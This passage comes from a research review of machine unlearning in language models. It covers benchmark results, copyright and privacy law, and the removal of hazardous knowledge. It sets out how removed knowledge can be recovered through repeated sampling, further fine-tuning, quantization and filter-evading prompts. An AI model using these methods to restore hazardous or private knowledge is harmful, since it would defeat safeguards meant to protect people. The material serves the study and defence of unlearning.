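MMLU also misses some damage. ZJUKLAB's merged model scored 0.480 on it locally, close to the original model's score. But when Xu and colleagues asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the merged model answered with a string of sixes. They wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the style of the forget set, and accuracy on them fell from 0.88 to 0.35. They suspect that the model learned to repeat digits because so many answers in the forget set were numbers.

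### How NGDiff did

JU-CSE-NLP'25, a team from Jadavpur University, used NGDiff and came eleventh on the 7B model. *JU-CSE-NLP’25 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Naskar, Samitinjaya and colleagues, 2025) reports task and membership scores of zero and an MMLU accuracy of 0.495. A model that had forgotten nothing would get almost exactly these scores. On the 1B model, the membership score was 0.929 but the task score was again zero, which suggests that the method damaged performance on the retain set.

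This is weak evidence against NGDiff itself. To save computation, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They also replaced NGDiff's learning-rate rule with one that picks the step best matching the retain gradient. Naskar and colleagues report that LoRA trained about 48 million parameters in the 1B model and 314 million in the 7B model, or roughly 5% of each. These figures don't support their view that the 7B result was worse because LoRA changed a smaller fraction of the larger model.

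### The missing retrained model

The organizers didn't compare the entries with a retrained model because they would have had to repeat OLMo's pretraining. The final version of LUME adds a substitute, an OLMo model fine-tuned only on the retain set. This model answered none of the forget-set questions correctly. It still scored 0.2 for regurgitation on that set, because a sensible continuation of a story repeats some of its names.

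On the competition's scale, 0.2 is a forget score of 0.8. AILS-NTUA, ZJUKLAB and YNU all scored above 0.9 on regurgitation in every task. Their models' outputs therefore overlapped less with the forget texts than those of a model never fine-tuned on them, and the scoring rewards this over-unlearning.

The substitute is close to a true retrained model for the invented documents but less reliable for the real biographies, which were already in OLMo's pretraining data. The membership test uses only those biographies. The ideal AUC of 0.5 is also an assumption. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.46 for OLMo before any fine-tuning on LUME, which would give a membership score of 0.92 instead of 1.

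### Recovery by repeated sampling

None of these tests involves asking the model the same question many times. Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed models usually sample instead, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, and lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely.

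Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what sampling brings back. Three of the six authors also worked on BLUR, though Bu was not among them. Their measure is the expected worst leak among k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

Each S scores one answer from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals the forgotten fact). If a model reveals a phone number in 1% of its answers, leak@1 is 0.01, but leak@128 is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72. Greedy decoding would probably show no leak. Once sampling happens to produce the first token of a forgotten answer, the model often completes the rest with high confidence.

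The table shows TOFU results at temperature 1 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of the authors. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
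| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Much of BLUR-NPO's increase in measured leakage, from 0.109 to 0.552, comes from guessing. The retrained model, which was never trained on these authors, rises from 0.169 to 0.622. Many questions, such as those about a writer's field of study, have only a few plausible answers, so 128 attempts will often include the right one. NPO and gradient difference do leak more than the retrained model, while BLUR-NPO leaks slightly less at every k in the table.

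On MUSE-News, BLUR-NPO rose from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.79 at k = 128, and NPO rose from 0.23 to 0.94. At least some of the 0.79 is probably guessing, but the table of these results doesn't include the retrained model, so we can't tell from it how much. In one example, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that used to be 666, and at least one of 64 samples from the retrained model gave the correct number, 669.

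RULE, the proposed method, searches for leaks during unlearning. In each round, the current model answers every forget question several times, a scorer picks out the answers that leak, and these are added to the forget set for the next round. On TOFU, this nearly eliminated leaks and left the retain score slightly above the retrained model's. But the leak score of 0.041 was far below the retrained model's 0.622, which is over-unlearning. In principle, someone could sample many answers and look for the plausible one that never appears. RULE was less effective on MUSE-News, where its leak score was 0.68 at k = 128 and its retain score was 0.20, down from 0.32 before unlearning.

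Leakage also depends on the decoding settings. On TOFU, it stayed nearly constant as k grew when sampling was limited to the few most probable tokens, even at temperature 1. A company can enforce this limit when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when people download the model and run it themselves.

### Recovery by further training

Anyone with the parameters can also train the model further, and some companies let customers do this without giving them the parameters. If the new training text contains the forgotten facts, it isn't surprising that the model relearns them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* whether the facts come back when the new text doesn't contain them.

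In one experiment, the team used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's authors. For each author, they chose one book and set aside every question and answer that mentioned its title. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on some of the remaining material and checked whether it produced the missing title. It did so in more than 70% of cases when unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning and more than about 40 steps of further training both made recovery harder. A similar experiment with Llama 2 recovered the name Hermione Granger from Harry Potter text that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger".

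A simpler experiment suggests why this works. The team had a model memorize lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. It then trained the model further on only the parts of the lists that ended at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, the model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 test cases. It did so in 23 cases when the pair had occurred three times and in none when it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the association between them in place, so "Mark" returned when "Anthony" became probable again.

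Hu and colleagues didn't test NGDiff or BLUR, but they warn that unlearning with LoRA may be especially easy to reverse. This matters for the competition because AILS-NTUA and ZJUKLAB both used LoRA, and the models were scored without further training.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes earlier accounts of which training texts bring removed knowledge back. It finds that sharing a topic with the removed material plays only a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. This could be a particular problem for benchmarks such as TOFU and LUME, where many questions follow the same pattern.

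### Recovery by quantization

Knowledge can also return without any new training. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, and many people use it just to run a model on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind NPO, quantized models that had unlearned the MUSE collections. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two ways of protecting the retain set. With such protection, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after quantization to four bits they had 83%. In one case on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to 89%.

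Quantization can bring back removed knowledge because it rounds parameters. In a group of parameters whose largest absolute value is m, quantization to N bits rounds each one to a multiple of m / 2^(N−1). With m = 0.8 and four bits, the multiples are 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.51 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With eight bits, the multiples are 0.00625 apart, so the two values stay distinct. Unlearning usually makes small changes because large ones damage the retain set. MUSE's learning rate, for example, is one thirtieth of the peak rate used to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

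Zhang and colleagues tried larger learning rates, limited to the parts of the model most tied to the forget set. This reduced recovery, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings and the unlearned models were unstable. Their experiments don't cover NGDiff or BLUR. NGDiff chooses its step size to keep the retain loss low, so its changes may also be small enough to disappear in rounding, but this would need to be tested.

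### Defences

One defence from 2025, NPO-SAM, prepares the model for changes to its parameters. As the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, ordinary NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the forget objective, where a small change to the parameters is enough to undo the unlearning. NPO-SAM instead minimizes the worst value that the forget objective f takes anywhere near the current parameters θ:

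minimize over θ: max f(θ + δ) over all changes δ of length at most ρ

NPO-SAM also includes the usual retain term. For example, suppose f(θ) = hθ²/2 for a single parameter θ, where h is the curvature. Moving θ by 0.1 from the minimum at θ = 0 raises f by 0.5 if h is 100, but only by 0.005 if h is 1. NPO-SAM favours the flatter minimum, where h is 1.

NPO-SAM protects only against parameter changes up to a set size, ρ, which an attacker can exceed by training for longer. It also isn't designed to resist repeated sampling, which doesn't change the parameters. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO-SAM on MUSE-News, leakage rose with the number of samples, as it did for the other methods.

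*Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes breaking up the repeated sentence structure of the forget set before unlearning. In its experiments, this consistently reduced recovery of the removed knowledge and sped up forgetting. The defence targets further training on harmless text, so it protects less against someone who has part of the forgotten material. As of May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still described the underlying mechanism as poorly understood. It cited earlier tests in which further training recovered more than 88% of the removed knowledge.

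A company that keeps the parameters private can also filter out questions about the forgotten material, though filters don't help once the parameters are public. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such filters might stop their attack, at least until someone finds a wording that gets past them.

Certified unlearning, the standard based on DP, handles later changes better. Its bound still holds if someone samples from the model, rounds its parameters or trains it on other data, because the retrained model used for comparison goes through the same steps. Tests of approximate methods could use that comparison too. If further training brings back a fact in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, unlearning had left some information about that fact in the model.

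## What the methods offer for copyright, personal data and hazardous knowledge

"Unlearning" can refer to two goals, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call removal and suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the parameters, as retraining without that data does. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter between the model and its users. By these definitions, NGDiff and BLUR are suppression methods. They change the parameters but don't guarantee that the forget set's influence is gone.

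Removing data from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs are separate goals, and achieving one doesn't achieve the other. A model that no longer outputs a phone number may still store it, and a model retrained without certain pictures can still produce something very like them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all have Creative Commons licences. Those images include people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse without being trained on any of Disney's unlicensed pictures.

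The value of differential privacy or unlearning depends on what a law or safety policy requires a developer to remove, and on who might try to recover it. Someone who has downloaded the model's parameters has far more ways to do so than someone typing questions into a chatbot.

### Copyright

A copyright holder can object to outputs that reproduce a work, or to the model itself on the grounds that its parameters contain a copy. An output filter may block those outputs, but it doesn't change the parameters.

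In November 2025 a Munich court upheld a copyright claim that covered the model itself as well as its output. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court counted the lyrics as reproduced both when the model memorized them and when users received them. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the copies made while preparing the training data, but not the training itself.

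The lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered this irrelevant because the model could still output them in recognisable form. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

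A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK. It still argued that importing the model into the UK was unlawful because the weights (parameters) were an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that on the evidence the weights had never contained or stored such copies. According to a summary on Mondaq, the judge accepted that intangible electronic items could be infringing articles, but only if they are or contain a copy.

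These rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich case concerned lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, whereas the London court found that Stable Diffusion stored no photographs. Stability AI might have lost if its model had memorized Getty's pictures, and OpenAI might have had a better defence if ChatGPT hadn't memorized the lyrics.

Getty's appeal could change this. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which Getty says doesn't require an actual copy. The case goes before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty won on this point, unlearning might be no defence, because liability would depend on how the developer made the model, not on what the model now stores. The effect could still be narrow, because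 only the downloadable version brings the weights into the UK (Taylor Wessing, 2026), so a model that runs on servers abroad would presumably not be covered.

Suppression is more useful against legal claims about a model's outputs. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

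Unlearning might also help with a claim like GEMA's, if no prompt could then make the model produce the lyrics. But quantization brought back most of what models had unlearned about the Harry Potter books, and a claimant could use a similar result as evidence that the copy had never been removed. A court would have to decide how hard the lyrics must be to recover before the parameters no longer count as containing a copy.

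Unlearning can also remove more than copyright covers. As Bogen and colleagues explain, US copyright protects the expression in a work but not its facts or ideas. On MUSE-Books, a Llama2-7B model retrained without the Harry Potter novels still scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about them. With BLUR-NPO, Reisizadeh and colleagues reduced the score on these questions to zero, but the retain-set score also fell from 66.9 to 52.7. A developer who only needed to stop the model from reciting the novels would have accepted that loss to remove knowledge that the law didn't require them to remove.

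However, forgetting the exact text may not be enough. The forget loss measures only how probable particular texts are, while infringement in the US depends on "substantial similarity", which courts judge case by case and no formula captures. For example, copying the same colour scheme may infringe one work's copyright but not another's.

DP limits memorization from the start, which could help if the legal problem is a copy in the parameters, but VaultGemma's guarantee covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A novel of 100,000 words fills roughly 130 sequences, so the joint epsilon for a single copy is about 260, which is too high to protect it. Pirated editions, excerpts and quotations weaken the guarantee further for a popular book. Song lyrics fit into one sequence, but a well-known song may be on hundreds of websites. The noise may still prevent memorization in practice, as it did for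 every sample Google tested, but a developer would have to show this with tests because the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data, with exceptions such as legal obligations and some research. Bogen and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether this right extends to models trained on the data, though researchers often assume that it does.

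Suppressing information without deleting it can sometimes be enough. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain results from the EU versions of its search engine, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data.

A model falls under the GDPR unless it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out the test in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set from the model or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities decide case by case and must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

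By this standard, a good score under greedy decoding is weak evidence, because repeated sampling can still extract the data. A small epsilon is stronger evidence, but only for data that appear in few records.

DP and unlearning on request also protect different people. Unlearning helps only those who ask, while DP covers everyone in the training data, including people who never find out they are in it, and doesn't require the developer to know whose data are where. But DP doesn't address objections to the use of the data. Someone who never consented may want their records out of the training set even if the model would never reveal them, and the developer then has to retrain the model or use an equivalent method.

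If a person's home address appears on 40 web pages and each page has an epsilon of 2, the joint epsilon is 80, and the guarantee is meaningless. A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single record, so that epsilon applies to the person. This is practical for hospital notes or customer messages, which already carry a patient or account number, but text from the web isn't sorted by person.

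Unlearning has the same problem later. Suppose the developer finds 30 of the 40 pages and puts them in the forget set. If the other ten are in the retain set, each step trains the model to keep the address it is supposed to forget. It is also unclear how much a deletion request should cover. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should include family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background.

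Even after perfect removal, the model could still infer facts about a person. If a user supplies someone's age and address, the model may guess that person's health from what it learned about similar people. DP doesn't prevent this, since it allows a model to learn what many records have in common. A filter could block such answers, but to recognise them it may need the information that the person wanted deleted.

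Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, nevertheless consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the targets are specific and identifiable. They also warn that unlearning requests arrive one after another, so the damage each round does to the model adds to the damage from earlier rounds.

For fine-tuning on records that identify each person, DP is probably the better choice. For a general model trained on web text, a developer could collect deletion requests, leave the data out of the next full training run, and use filters until then. Waiting for the next run may be too slow for some laws. California's privacy act, for example, gives companies 45 days, which they can extend to 90.

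### Hazardous knowledge

DP has little to offer against hazardous knowledge, because such knowledge is usually spread over many documents. Most of the research is about unlearning, and much of it relies on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Each has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

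Reisizadeh and colleagues tested BLUR on the biology and cybersecurity questions with Zephyr-7B, an open-weight language model. Besides BLUR-NPO, they tried a version called BLUR-RMU, which uses the losses of an earlier method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. At one chosen layer i, its forget loss is

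‖Mᵢ(x; θ) − c·u‖²

Mᵢ(x; θ) is the activation for a text x, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the length. Lowering this loss pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless value. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text close to the original model's. BLUR-RMU combines the two gradients with BLUR's update rule.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
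| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| NPO | 42.5 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| BLUR-NPO | 27.6 | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR-RMU | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

BLUR-RMU lowered accuracy on both hazardous subjects to nearly the level of guessing and reduced the MMLU score by only 1.1 points. The choice of losses mattered a great deal, since BLUR-NPO caused about as much forgetting but reduced MMLU by nearly ten points.

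MMLU scores could hide damage to harmless biology knowledge, though, because only four of the test's 57 subjects are closely related to biology. If all subjects counted equally and the whole loss fell on those four, their scores would have dropped by about 16 points on average. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of damage "concept bleeding". Hazardous and legitimate science share vocabulary and reasoning, so updates that remove hazardous knowledge also weaken legitimate knowledge.

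A score near 25% doesn't show the model is ignorant, either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. A model that knew no hazardous biology but was good at multiple-choice tests could therefore score well above 25%. BLUR-RMU's 26.9% may mean the model can no longer process such questions properly, which is what RMU's loss encourages.

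The BLUR paper has no recovery tests. Other researchers have recovered hazardous knowledge from models that appeared to have unlearned it.

#### Filtering the data before training

One option is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered data. Such a model is in effect the one a developer would get by retraining without the unwanted data, except that the developer trains it this way the first time.

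Their software searched each document for terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept without further checks. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

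The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

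O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They expect obtaining good training data to be harder, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Their filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material it finds through web search. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with such a passage.

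#### Distilling the unlearned model

Filtering training data can't help with a model that has already been trained. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes unlearning first and then distilling the unlearned model, which means training a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of this "teacher".

The first experiment undermines a common test of unlearning. Researchers took small language models that had learned both English and Korean, and trained them to match the outputs of a model that had learned only English. The match was nearly perfect, but when the researchers trained the matched model and the English-only model on Korean, the matched model learned it much faster. A model that started from random parameters and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

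A model can behave exactly like the retrained model and still contain what it was supposed to forget. TOFU's comparison of answers can't detect this. Certified unlearning would rule this out if epsilon and delta were small, because the certification compares the distributions of the models themselves.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

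θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise and β sets its strength. The student is identical to the unlearned model at α = 0 and retains nothing of it at α = 1. Higher values of α slowed relearning but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

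These figures come from small models and simple tasks, such as forgetting Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, distillation slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it trained the student model too little. For a company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, unlearning first would add little cost.

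#### Dual-use knowledge and private weights

Both filtering and distillation require someone to decide which knowledge is dangerous. Barez and colleagues expect that defining what to remove will often take several rounds of adjustment. They count dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, among the hardest cases. A model can also rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless parts. For example, it can combine basic programming concepts into a security exploit, and removing all of those concepts would also remove its ability to program.

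They add that forgetting can create blind spots. A model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities may fail to recognise them or avoid them in its own code. Whether an explanation is dangerous also depends on who receives it, but changing the parameters affects security engineers and attackers alike.

This is a good argument against relying on unlearning alone. It is a weaker argument against removing specialised knowledge that few users need, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

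The case for unlearning is also better when users can't change the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning, customers can't quantize it or train it further, but they can still try many prompts, sample repeatedly and paste in documents. Filters on prompts and answers stop many of these attempts but probably not all, and a prompt that gets past them would reach a model that answers poorly. BLUR-RMU's results are most relevant to this setting, although the team tested the method only with ordinary multiple-choice questions, not with prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

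A company that keeps its model's weights private can also give users different levels of access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. A model trained on data filtered to exclude this knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt, so a vetted virologist could still get help.
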